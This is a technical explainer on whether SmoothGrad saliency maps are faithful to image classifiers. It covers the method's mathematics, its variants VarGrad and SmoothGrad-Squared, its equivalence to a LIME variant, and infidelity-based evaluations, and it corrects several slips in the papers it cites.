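# Are SmoothGrad saliency maps faithful? How the faithfulness of gradient-based explanations is measured

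## Saliency maps and what it means for one to be faithful

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each feature of a model's input, meant to show how much each feature mattered to the model's output. Some papers call it an attribution map. For an image, the features are pixels, and people usually view the map as a heat map the same size as the image. Researchers make saliency maps mostly for neural networks that classify images, but also for text, medical scans and climate forecasts.

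SmoothGrad makes a saliency map by averaging a network's gradient over many noisy copies of the same input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *SmoothGrad* to reduce the visual noise in maps that come straight from the gradient. The resulting maps look cleaner, but researchers have reached conflicting answers about whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model actually produces its output. Much of the conflict comes from different views of what a map should be faithful to.

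### The class score and its gradient

An image classifier takes an image x, computes a class score S(x) for each possible class, and outputs the class with the highest score. The gradient of a class score is the list of its partial derivatives, ∂S/∂xᵢ, one for each input feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. This list is called the plain gradient when it is used as a saliency map without averaging. On photographs, the plain gradient often looks grainy, with scattered pixels highlighted for no apparent reason.

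A linear model shows what a gradient leaves out. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a formula that predicts total capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10) whatever the amounts invested, so another dollar in the second investment adds nearly ten times as much as another dollar in the first. If an investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 come from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. (The paper prints 1,000 for the last figure, but its own total shows that this is a slip.) The gradient therefore ranks the second investment higher, while weight times input ranks the first higher. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient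 is the right measure for deciding where to put the next dollar and weight times input is the right measure for explaining where the present total came from.

Contributions lose information too. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) has an example that amounts to the model f = x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1). The output is 2 and each feature contributes +1. A reader can't tell from these contributions alone that raising x₁ raises the output, raising x₂ lowers it, and raising both by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

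The literature has several names for this split. Ancona and colleagues distinguish local from global attribution, while *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) uses "sensitivity" for the gradient and "saliency" for the gradient multiplied by the input. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, multiplying by the input prevents a black ball on a white background from ever showing up on the map, however much the classifier depends on it.

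In nonlinear networks, the gradient can also go wrong because of saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient and the gradient times the input are both zero, even though the feature accounts for the entire output, which would fall from 1 to 0 if x fell to 0.

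### Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Experiments on SmoothGrad nearly always compare it with other methods, and three of them come up often enough to need a definition here.

Integrated Gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), runs the ordinary backward pass but, at each ReLU, zeroes every entry where the forward input or the incoming gradient is negative, so the result is no longer a true gradient. *Grad-CAM* (2016) averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map in a convolutional layer to get one weight per map. It then sums the maps using those weights and keeps the positive part, which gives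 a coarse map (14 by 14 cells for some common networks).

Integrated Gradients handles the saturated example by averaging the slope along the path from a reference, here x = 0, to the input. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference, a property called completeness.

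However, attributions that add up to the correct total can rank features differently at two inputs where the model responds to small changes in the same way. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) use a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. Its slopes are 3 and 1 at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4). With reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the first point and (10, 6) at the second, so x₂ ranks higher at the first point and x₁ ranks higher at the second.

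Srinivas and Fleuret prove that in general no saliency map, whatever method produces it, can both depend only on the linear piece in which the input lies and contain enough information to recover the output. This is because a linear model of D features has D weights and a constant, or D + 1 numbers, while a map has room for only D.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Earlier papers had often conflated the two. A map that neatly outlines the gazelle in a photograph is plausible, but it is faithful only if the network used the gazelle's pixels. A map can also be faithful without being plausible. Smilkov and colleagues allow that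 the speckle in a plain gradient map may accurately describe the network, because pixels scattered across the image may be central to its decision. If so, a method that removes the speckle also removes accurate information about the network.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and need no explanation. They also reject tests that measure how well people perform with the explanation's help. They imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking maps and do better at their task, but they would learn nothing about how the classifier works, because the highlights are chosen at random within each category.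 If a judge relies on such a system to predict reoffending, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind.

By that standard, the original case for SmoothGrad concerned plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye, for instance by checking whether the highlights fell on the object. They said they did this because there was no ground truth for a quantitative test. These comparisons are not evidence for or against the method's faithfulness.

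Papers use the word "faithfulness" loosely. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, treat "fidelity" as a synonym and found that different papers use the same term for different quantities. Faithfulness is also better treated as a matter of degree. As *Grad-CAM* notes, a fully faithful explanation would be the complete description of the network, and anything shorter loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect that a determined critic can find a counterexample to any method, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

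### What a map can be faithful to

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a faithful map to identify all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. But "influence" has at least three possible meanings, and a map can do well under one and badly under another.

The narrowest thing a saliency map can be faithful to is the slope of the class score at the input itself. By this standard, the plain gradient is perfect by definition, and a method that averages gradients can at best equal it. The slope has practical uses. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that weather forecasters compute the same quantity, which they call "adjoint sensitivity", to trace how a forecast depends on its starting conditions. But the slope holds only at a point, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) warns that moving a single pixel may produce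 a very different map.

A more demanding target is the change in output under a finite perturbation, such as greying out a patch or adding visible noise. This change is easy to measure, but there are many perturbations to choose from, and they give conflicting results. One reason is that a group of pixels can matter a great deal even when no single pixel in it does. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a bicycle, which is still obvious after any one pixel is removed but much harder to recognise without all the pixels of a wheel.

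Ancona and colleagues found an example of this in a network that classifies handwritten digits. On an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, while a method that blanks one pixel at a time did not. When they deleted pixels in order from highest score to lowest, the one-at-a-time map's order changed the output more at first, but the Integrated Gradients order changed it more from about 20 pixels on, so the better map depended on how many pixels were deleted. They also proved that none of the methods they compared can predict the effect of removing every possible set of features unless the model behaves linearly.

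Any score for this kind of faithfulness therefore depends on the choice of perturbation. This includes infidelity, which measures the gap between the output changes a map predicts and those that occur. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) accordingly interprets its own scores as faithfulness under one protocol. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adds that gradient-type maps must be multiplied by the input to estimate an output change, and recommends comparing them separately from maps that estimate it directly.

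However, people often want to know which features the model relies on across the data. *Grad-CAM* describes a network trained to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 search-engine pictures for each. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but less well at test time (82%), and the maps suggested that it had learned to rely on faces and hairstyles. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes the same danger in a car classifier that uses the highway behind the car. A feature the model usually relies on may play no part in its output for a particular picture, and a single map, however accurate, is weak evidence of what the model relies on in general.

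The saturated function from earlier shows how all three can differ. At x = 2, its slope is zero. Changing x from 2 to 0 changes the output by 1, while changing it to 1.5 has no effect. Reliance across the data depends on the range of the inputs. If they are spread between 0 and 1, the output follows x everywhere, but if they are all above 1, the output is constant. Scores of zero and one are therefore both defensible for the same feature.

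### Why there is no true map to compare with

A saliency map for an ordinary trained network usually cannot be checked against a correct map, because nobody has one. The exception is a map meant to show only the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, which the plain gradient gives exactly. The network's owner can read every weight and compute the output for any input, but there is no agreed way to turn millions of weights into one number per pixel.

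Even complete knowledge of a function does not determine a single correct set of scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with reference (0, 0). The output rises from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. Integrated Gradients assigns all of this change to x₁. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the features from reference to input one at a time and averages over the possible orders, assigns ½ to each feature. Both sets of scores sum to the change in output, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

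Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more generally that scores have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and that asking which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed. The disagreements are large in practice. In a comparison they cite of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Even so, once someone has fixed the target and the perturbation, a map can be plainly wrong about that target.

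Human annotations cannot show whether a saliency map is faithful, because an outline drawn around an object records where the object is, and the network may have used something else. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly image in which their method also highlights pixels on the leaf, and this context may well contribute to the prediction. Akter et al. (2026) make the same point about tumour scans in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. Better overlap with the marked lesion is evidence about location, but it does not establish that the classifier relies on the lesion more.

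Perturbing the image avoids relying on human opinion, but the results can be ambiguous. If the network's score drops after the top-ranked pixels are blanked, the map may have identified the important pixels, or the score may have dropped because the network was never trained on images with blanked regions. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished between artifacts of the perturbation, flaws in the model, and flaws in the explanation method.

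*Grad-CAM* used a stand-in as its reference, a map of how much the class score changed when each patch of the image was masked. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with this map was 0.254, against 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, and the paper concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful. The comparison measured only agreement with the effect of masking patches, and even Grad-CAM's agreement was weak.

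Every test of SmoothGrad uses a substitute for the true map. Theoretical work uses changes in the model's output that researchers can calculate or prove theorems about. Removal tests delete pixels in the order a map ranks them and measure the effect on either the unchanged model or a new one trained on the altered images. Randomization tests scramble the model's weights or its training labels and check whether the map changes. Other experiments plant known features in the data, so the experimenter knows beforehand which ones a successful model has to use.

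## How SmoothGrad works and what it computes

SmoothGrad leaves the network unchanged and averages its gradients. For an image x, Smilkov and colleagues compute

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), for k = 1 to n,

where M is the plain gradient of a class score, n is the number of copies, and εₖ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Every pixel value in every copy gets its own random draw.

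### The algorithm and its settings

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a noise level. Smilkov and colleagues express it as a percentage of the range of pixel values, so 10% noise on a scale from 0 to 1 means σ = 0.1.
2. Make n copies of the image and add fresh noise to each.
3. Compute the gradient of the same class score at each copy.
4. Average the gradients pixel by pixel, keeping their signs.
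5. Convert the averages into a picture.

The cost is n times that of a plain gradient.

Smilkov and colleagues chose both settings by looking at the maps. On photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, 10 to 20% noise seemed to best balance the sharpness of the map with preserving the structure of the image, though the ideal level varied between images. The maps became smoother as n rose, with little visible change beyond 50 copies. Some later experiments use fewer, such as those in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), which averaged 15 noisy estimates per image.

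Three display choices then affect what a viewer sees. The first is whether to keep the gradient's sign. The gradient can be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, so Smilkov and colleagues took absolute values for ImageNet and got clearer pictures. The sign is worth keeping for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because the digits are always white and a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class. The second choice is whether to cap the scores. Smilkov and colleagues capped them at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map can look almost entirely black. The third is whether to multiply the map by the input, as some methods do. This gives sharper pictures, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge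 in the product even if the gradient map has none.

These choices can also change the order in which a removal test deletes pixels. Capping only creates ties among the top 1% of pixels. Taking absolute values moves pixels with strongly negative scores from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and multiplying by the input can reorder the whole ranking.

### The evidence in the 2017 paper

Smilkov and colleagues tried the method on Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, and on a small convolutional network for MNIST. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged that SmoothGrad consistently gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, highlighting the object and not the background. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but was prone to fail on images with a uniform background. SmoothGrad helped most on those images.

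They also looked at images containing two objects, such as a cat and a dog. They made a map for each class, scaled both from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. SmoothGrad appeared to separate the objects best and Guided Backpropagation worst.

They explain the cleaner maps by proposing that the gradient fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. To illustrate this, they took an image and a noisy version that looked identical to a person, moved from one to the other in small steps, and recorded the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel. The derivatives changed substantially along the way, even relative to the largest derivative anywhere in the image, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. They concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at any one point.

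Smilkov and colleagues called this account a conjecture and did not test the maps quantitatively. They allowed that SmoothGrad might work for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. Their plot is good evidence that the gradient can change quickly, but it doesn't establish that the changes are meaningless. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still described it as uncertain whether the noise in gradient maps reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

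The paper also reports that training a network on noisy images makes its maps cleaner, and that adding noise both during training and when computing the map gives the cleanest maps. However, training with noise produces a different network, so the cleaner map describes that network rather than the original.

### The gradient of a blurred model

Whatever the reason for the cleaner maps, there is a precise answer to what SmoothGrad computes. Define a blurred model whose score at x is the mean of the original scores over all noisy copies of x:

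S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ε)].

A small shift in x shifts every noisy copy by the same amount, so the change in the mean score equals the mean of the changes in the individual scores. Therefore

∇S_σ(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)].

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side from n random samples. With enough samples, it gives the gradient of the blurred model.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, derive this from the standard property of convolution that blurring a function and then differentiating it gives the same result as differentiating first and then blurring. They also prove that the sample average is unbiased and converges as the number of samples n grows. The noise level σ therefore determines which blurred model the map describes. Taking more samples makes that description more accurate but can't make up for a badly chosen noise level. *Soft Deterministic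 Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) notes that the gradient of the blurred function approaches that of the original as σ shrinks to zero.

The two sides of the equation can differ if the model's output has jumps. A step function has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad would return zero, but the blurred step has a positive slope everywhere. ReLU networks avoid this problem because their class scores have kinks but no jumps.

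SmoothGrad averages the derivatives for the same pixel across noisy images. It doesn't combine the scores of neighbouring pixels, as blurring a picture would combine their values. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat SmoothGrad as an estimator whose formal properties come from the blurred model.

### A worked example

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(300x) shows how large the effect can be. Its graph stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, but its slope is 1 + 3 cos(300x), which swings between −2 and 4 and completes a cycle every 0.021 units. At some points the plain gradient is negative, even though the function rises over any distance longer than one cycle.

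Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the cosine term by exp(−(300σ)²/2). With σ = 0.01, this factor is about 0.011, so the smoothed slope is 1 + 0.033 cos(300x), which stays within about 0.03 of 1. With σ = 0.001, the factor is 0.956 and the slope still ranges between about −1.9 and 3.9, because the noise covers only a small part of each cycle.

These figures assume an unlimited number of samples. With σ = 0.01, a single sampled slope has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so an average of 50 is typically off by 0.3. Reducing the typical error to 0.03 takes about 5,000 samples. A map that has stopped changing visibly at 50 samples may still have considerable random error in individual pixels. Taking absolute values before averaging would also change the result, from 1 to about 2, because negative slopes would no longer cancel positive ones.

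*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) gives a more general account by treating the model as a sum of waves. Differentiation multiplies each wave by its frequency, so a ripple of height 0.01 can produce slopes of 3. Averaging over noise shrinks the highest-frequency waves most. For example, if the ripple were 0.01 sin(100x), noise with σ = 0.01 would leave about 60% of its effect on the slope. Together, differentiation and averaging favour a middle band of frequencies, which shifts when σ changes.

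Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached the apparently opposite conclusion that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expanded the average as a Taylor series and found the plain gradient plus terms in its higher derivatives, none of which they could identify as smoothing. But this is the Taylor series of a Gaussian blur, and the smoothing comes from the whole sum, not from any single term. In the sine example, the terms multiply the ripple in the slope by 1 − 4.5 + 10.125 − …, which adds up to 0.011, the same factor as before. The paper's theorem also assumes that the score has several continuous derivatives, which the raw scores of a ReLU network do not have.

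### SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

Two variants summarise the same noisy gradients differently. SmoothGrad-Squared takes the mean of their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper never described SmoothGrad-Squared, although it was the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code. Anyone who ran that code unchanged therefore used a different formula from the published one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used VarGrad in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) and credited the idea to Jaime Smith.

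A simple identity links the three methods. For one feature, let g₁, …, gₙ be its derivatives at the n noisy copies and let ḡ be their mean, which is the SmoothGrad score. The variance is

(1/n) Σ(gₖ − ḡ)² = (1/n) Σgₖ² − 2ḡ · (1/n) Σgₖ + ḡ².

Since (1/n) Σgₖ is ḡ, the last two terms combine to −ḡ². Rearranging gives

(1/n) Σgₖ² = ḡ² + variance.

A feature's SmoothGrad-Squared score is its VarGrad score plus the square of its SmoothGrad score. It therefore equals the square of the SmoothGrad score only if the gradient is the same for all the noisy copies.

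The difference can reverse a ranking. Add a second feature to the earlier example, so that f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(300x₁) + 2x₂, and explain the output at x₁ = π/600, where the cosine term is zero. With σ = 0.01 and many samples, the scores are as follows:

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 5.5 | 4 |
| VarGrad | 4.5 | 0 |

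SmoothGrad ranks x₂ first, but VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared rank x₁ first because their scores include the ripple that SmoothGrad averages away. VarGrad gives x₂ a score of zero because its slope never changes, even though the output rises by 2 for every unit of x₂. For the same reason, VarGrad gives every feature in a linear model a score of zero. More generally, Seo and colleagues prove that their series for VarGrad contains only higher derivatives of the class score, not the gradient at the input. Yet VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared far outperformed SmoothGrad when Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained the model.

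Changing the noise level can also reverse the ranking. With almost no noise, the SmoothGrad-Squared scores in this example are 1 and 4, so x₂ ranks first. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad-Squared can produce contradictory rankings in this way, and they show maps from ResNet-50, an image classifier, that vary with the settings. They attribute the contradictions to noise filtering out different frequencies. That explanation does not fit this example, where the score for x₁ rises towards 5.5 as the noise widens and then stays there, because squared gradients cannot cancel each other out.

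### The link to LIME

To explain a prediction, LIME makes perturbed copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. LIME does not use the original model's gradients. If the simple model is linear, its weights are the explanation.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a variant of LIME, converge to the same explanation if both use the same noise. C-LIME draws noisy copies from a Gaussian distribution around the input and fits a linear model by least squares. It leaves out LIME's distance weights and its penalty on complicated explanations.

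The proof starts from C-LIME's least-squares fit. When every feature has independent noise with variance σ², the weight on a feature equals the feature's covariance with the model's output, divided by σ². Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, shows that this covariance is σ² times the mean derivative of the output with respect to the feature. The weight therefore equals the mean derivative, which is what SmoothGrad estimates.

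With enough samples, SmoothGrad's scores are therefore also the weights of the linear model that best fits the network's outputs, in mean squared error, over the cloud of noisy inputs. In the sine example, the best-fitting line over a cloud with σ = 0.01 has a slope of about 1. Even the best linear model may fit the network's outputs poorly.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the theorem on small neural networks trained on three tabular datasets: simulated data with 2 features, Polish company bankruptcies with 15, and online shopping sessions with 11. The average distance between the two methods' explanations fell as the number of samples rose, and they found the methods equivalent in practice at about 100 samples.

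C-LIME is much harder to apply to images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a least-squares fit needs more samples than that to determine a unique set of weights. SmoothGrad gets a derivative for every value from each backward pass, so it can make a rough estimate from a few dozen samples. The theorem doesn't cover LIME as people usually run it, because by default LIME converts continuous features into discrete ones before fitting.

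The same paper proves a limit on how fast SmoothGrad's expected scores can change between nearby inputs. The limit is proportional to the model's largest gradient divided by σ, so wider noise gives more stable maps. The paper's constant of ½ is too small. For f(x) = |x|, whose gradient never exceeds 1 in size, the smoothed slope changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ at x = 0, above the claimed limit of 0.5/σ. Stability alone is weak evidence of quality, since a method that scored every pixel zero would be perfectly stable.

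### Noise outside the pixel range

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so adding it to an image can push pixel values outside their valid range. A black pixel, for example, already has the lowest valid value, so about half of the noisy copies push it below that. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 1,000 ImageNet images with 20% noise and 50 samples, and found that 12.62% of the noisy pixel values were out of range and that every image was affected. SmoothGrad's average therefore includes gradients at inputs that no real photograph could produce.

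Mucsányi and colleagues describe SmoothGrad as keeping each noisy image within the valid range, but the 2017 formula has no such step. Clipping the values would keep the images in range, but the noise would no longer be Gaussian, so the results about the blurred model and C-LIME would hold only approximately.

Zhou and colleagues propose AdaptGrad, which gives each pixel its own noise level according to how far its value is from the nearer end of the range. At their recommended setting, the noise's standard deviation σ is this distance divided by about 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, σ is 0.22 for a mid-grey value of 0.5, 0.045 for a value of 0.1, and zero for a value of 0 or 1.

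Zhou and colleagues argue that out-of-range samples cause the visual noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps even after many samples. AdaptGrad's maps look cleaner in their examples and score higher on sparseness, which measures how concentrated a map's scores are on a few pixels. On VGG16, another image classifier, sparseness was 0.561 for AdaptGrad, 0.542 for the plain gradient and 0.533 for SmoothGrad. However, AdaptGrad also adds less noise than SmoothGrad to every pixel that isn't close to mid-grey, so this comparison doesn't show whether the improvement comes from staying within the range or from using less noise. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their measures evaluate explanations only indirectly, and a sparse map can still highlight the wrong pixels.

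## Theory: when averaging gradients raises or lowers faithfulness

With enough samples, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a blurred version of the model, but people use it to explain the original. Whether the blur makes the map more or less faithful depends on the size of the input changes whose effects the map is supposed to predict. Two groups of researchers have reached opposite conclusions about SmoothGrad, largely because one tested maps on large changes to the input and the other measured how much they differ from the gradient at a single point.

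### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, score a map by how well it predicts changes in the model's output. Let Φ be the map for an input x, and let I be a random perturbation to subtract from x. If the map is read as a linear model, it predicts that the output will fall by I·Φ, which is each feature's change times its score, summed over the features. The output actually falls by f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is the mean squared gap between the two:

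INFD(Φ) = E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

A perfect infidelity score is zero. Whoever runs the test chooses the perturbations, which might replace the whole image with a black one, blank out random squares, or add noise. Infidelity is measured in units of the squared output, so scores for two different networks are not directly comparable.

The second measure, max-sensitivity, is the furthest the map can move when the input moves by at most a distance r:

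SENS(Φ) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Max-sensitivity measures stability, which alone doesn't establish faithfulness. But Yeh and colleagues prove that it is linked to infidelity. If the map changes much more between neighbouring inputs than the model's output does, infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. This is because the same perturbation then has nearly the same effect on the output at both inputs, so two very different maps can't both predict it.

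### The map with the lowest infidelity

Finding the map with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares regression. Each perturbation is a data point, the feature changes are the predictors, and the output change is the response. The best coefficients are

Φ* = (E[IIᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))],

provided that the perturbations vary enough for the matrix to have an inverse. Yeh and colleagues write the output change as I times the average gradient between x − I and x, which is the average that Integrated Gradients uses. They therefore describe the optimal map as a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, with IIᵀ in place of SmoothGrad's Gaussian weights.

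For the saturated function from the first section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the best score depends on the choice of perturbation. At x = 2, if every perturbation subtracts 2, the output falls by 1 and the best score is ½. If every perturbation subtracts 0.5, the output doesn't change and the best score is 0. If half of them subtract 2 and half subtract 0.5, the best score is 0.47, which is much closer to ½ than to 0 because least squares weights each perturbation by the square of its size.

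Yeh and colleagues show that several existing methods are optimal for particular perturbations. The plain gradient is the best map for tiny changes to one feature at a time. If features are set to zero one at a time, the best map times the input gives the drop in output for each feature, which is what occlusion measures. If random groups of features are set to zero, with suitable probabilities for groups of each size, the best map times the input gives the Shapley values, the scores that the Shapley-Shubik method assigns with zero as the reference. If the only perturbation replaces the whole image with a reference image, any map whose contributions add up to the total change in output is optimal.

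By the same argument that links it to C-LIME, SmoothGrad has the lowest possible infidelity for Gaussian perturbations with the same noise level. This guarantee does not extend to other perturbations, such as blanking out a patch.

### A theorem about smoothing

Yeh and colleagues also prove a result that covers any perturbation and any map. It says that the infidelity of the averaged map is at most

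C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the mean infidelity of the original maps at the noisy copies. Both constants are fractions of the same quantity, which is the mean squared error of the noisy copies' maps when they predict output changes at x itself.

C₁ measures how much the model's response to a perturbation varies between x and its noisy copies, relative to that error. It is small when the model's response is steady but the map changes a lot between copies. C₂ measures how much of the error remains after averaging. It is 1 if every copy's map is wrong by the same amount in the same direction, and close to 0 if overestimates cancel underestimates. Smoothing therefore helps most when the map is erratic, the model's response is steady and the errors cancel.

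The paper states the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2 (about 0.71), but this condition is too weak. The proof needs a positive denominator, which requires C₁ below ¼. At C₁ = 0.5, the denominator is −0.41, so the theorem would put an impossible negative upper limit on a mean of squares. Even when C₁ is below ¼, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if C₂ is smaller than the denominator. At C₁ = 0.04, for example, C₂ must be below 0.6.

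Applying the triangle inequality to the same quantities fixes the mistake and gives a denominator of (1 − √C₁)², which is valid for any C₁ below 1. The comparison is still with the average infidelity around x. Yeh and colleagues say this average is usually very close to the infidelity at x itself, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

They illustrate the idea with a function of two features, a and b, whose domain is divided into narrow strips. In one strip, the output depends only on a, and in the next only on b. At (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so b appears irrelevant. But raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very large region gives about (½, ½), which predicts this rise exactly. The plain gradient is still right about smaller changes. Raising b from 11.9 to 11.95 leaves the output at 16, while the averaged gradient predicts a small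 rise.

### Infidelity on real images

Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity on MNIST, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet, averaging over 50 images. For SmoothGrad, they drew 200 samples of uniform noise, up to 0.2 per pixel, instead of Gaussian noise. Zhou and colleagues showed that averaging with other kernels also gives the gradient of a blurred model, so using uniform noise changes only the shape of the blur.

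In the first row of the table, the perturbation changed the image to a black image with added noise. In the other rows, it blanked out squares, and the maps were multiplied by the input. The last column shows how far smoothing moved infidelity from the plain gradient's value towards the optimal map's.

| Test | Plain gradient | Smoothed | Optimal map | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noisy black image | 4.12 | 1.84 | 0.51 | 63% |
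| MNIST, squares | 2.38 | 1.89 | 0.46 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, squares | 15.99 | 13.94 | 2.27 | 15% |
| ImageNet, squares | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 | about 5% |

Smoothing helped in every row, but it made little difference on ImageNet, the dataset for which Smilkov and colleagues designed most of their examples. For instance, the infidelity of Guided Backpropagation on ImageNet stayed at 0.15 after smoothing. The large improvement on handwritten digits is therefore weak evidence that smoothing helps much on photographs.

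The scores also make poor maps look better than they are. Yeh and colleagues multiplied each map by the best possible constant before calculating its infidelity. A useless map can be multiplied by zero, so its score is never worse than that of a map that predicts no change. The results don't include such an all-zero map. On CIFAR-10, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all scored between 15.99 and 16.03, as one would expect if all three predicted almost nothing.

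Smoothing improved both infidelity and max-sensitivity for nearly every method and dataset that Yeh and colleagues tested, though they say it did so for all of them. On CIFAR-10, the plain gradient's max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15. On ImageNet, the optimal map was the most faithful, with the lowest infidelity, but also the least stable, with a max-sensitivity of 1.33 against 0.59 for the smoothed gradient.

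Too much smoothing can make an explanation less faithful. When Yeh and colleagues widened the noise on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

They also tested whether lower infidelity helps people work out what a model uses. They made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one model that relied on the animal and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people saw maps from both models and said which half each model used. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, 50% with smoothed gradients, 53% with Integrated Gradients and 88% with the map that minimised infidelity.

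Guessing would give 50%. Each method had only 32 answers, so the difference between plain and smoothed gradients is a single answer. Smoothing cut infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but this made no detectable difference to the users. The optimal map also had an unfair advantage, because its perturbations blanked out the left or right half of the image, and those halves were the two possible answers to the question.

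Yeh and colleagues also randomized the final layer of a ResNet-50 and measured the rank correlation between the maps from before and after. A high correlation is a bad sign because it means the map barely depends on what that layer learned. Smoothing lowered the correlation from 0.17 to 0.10 for signed maps but raised it from 0.57 to 0.62 for maps of absolute values.

### Fidelity to the plain gradient

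Ye and Farnia (2025) conclude in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* that smoothing lowers fidelity. They measure fidelity error as the distance between the smoothed map and the unsmoothed map for the same input, which is the narrowest of the targets in the first section. The plain gradient has zero error by this definition, so SmoothGrad can at best match it.

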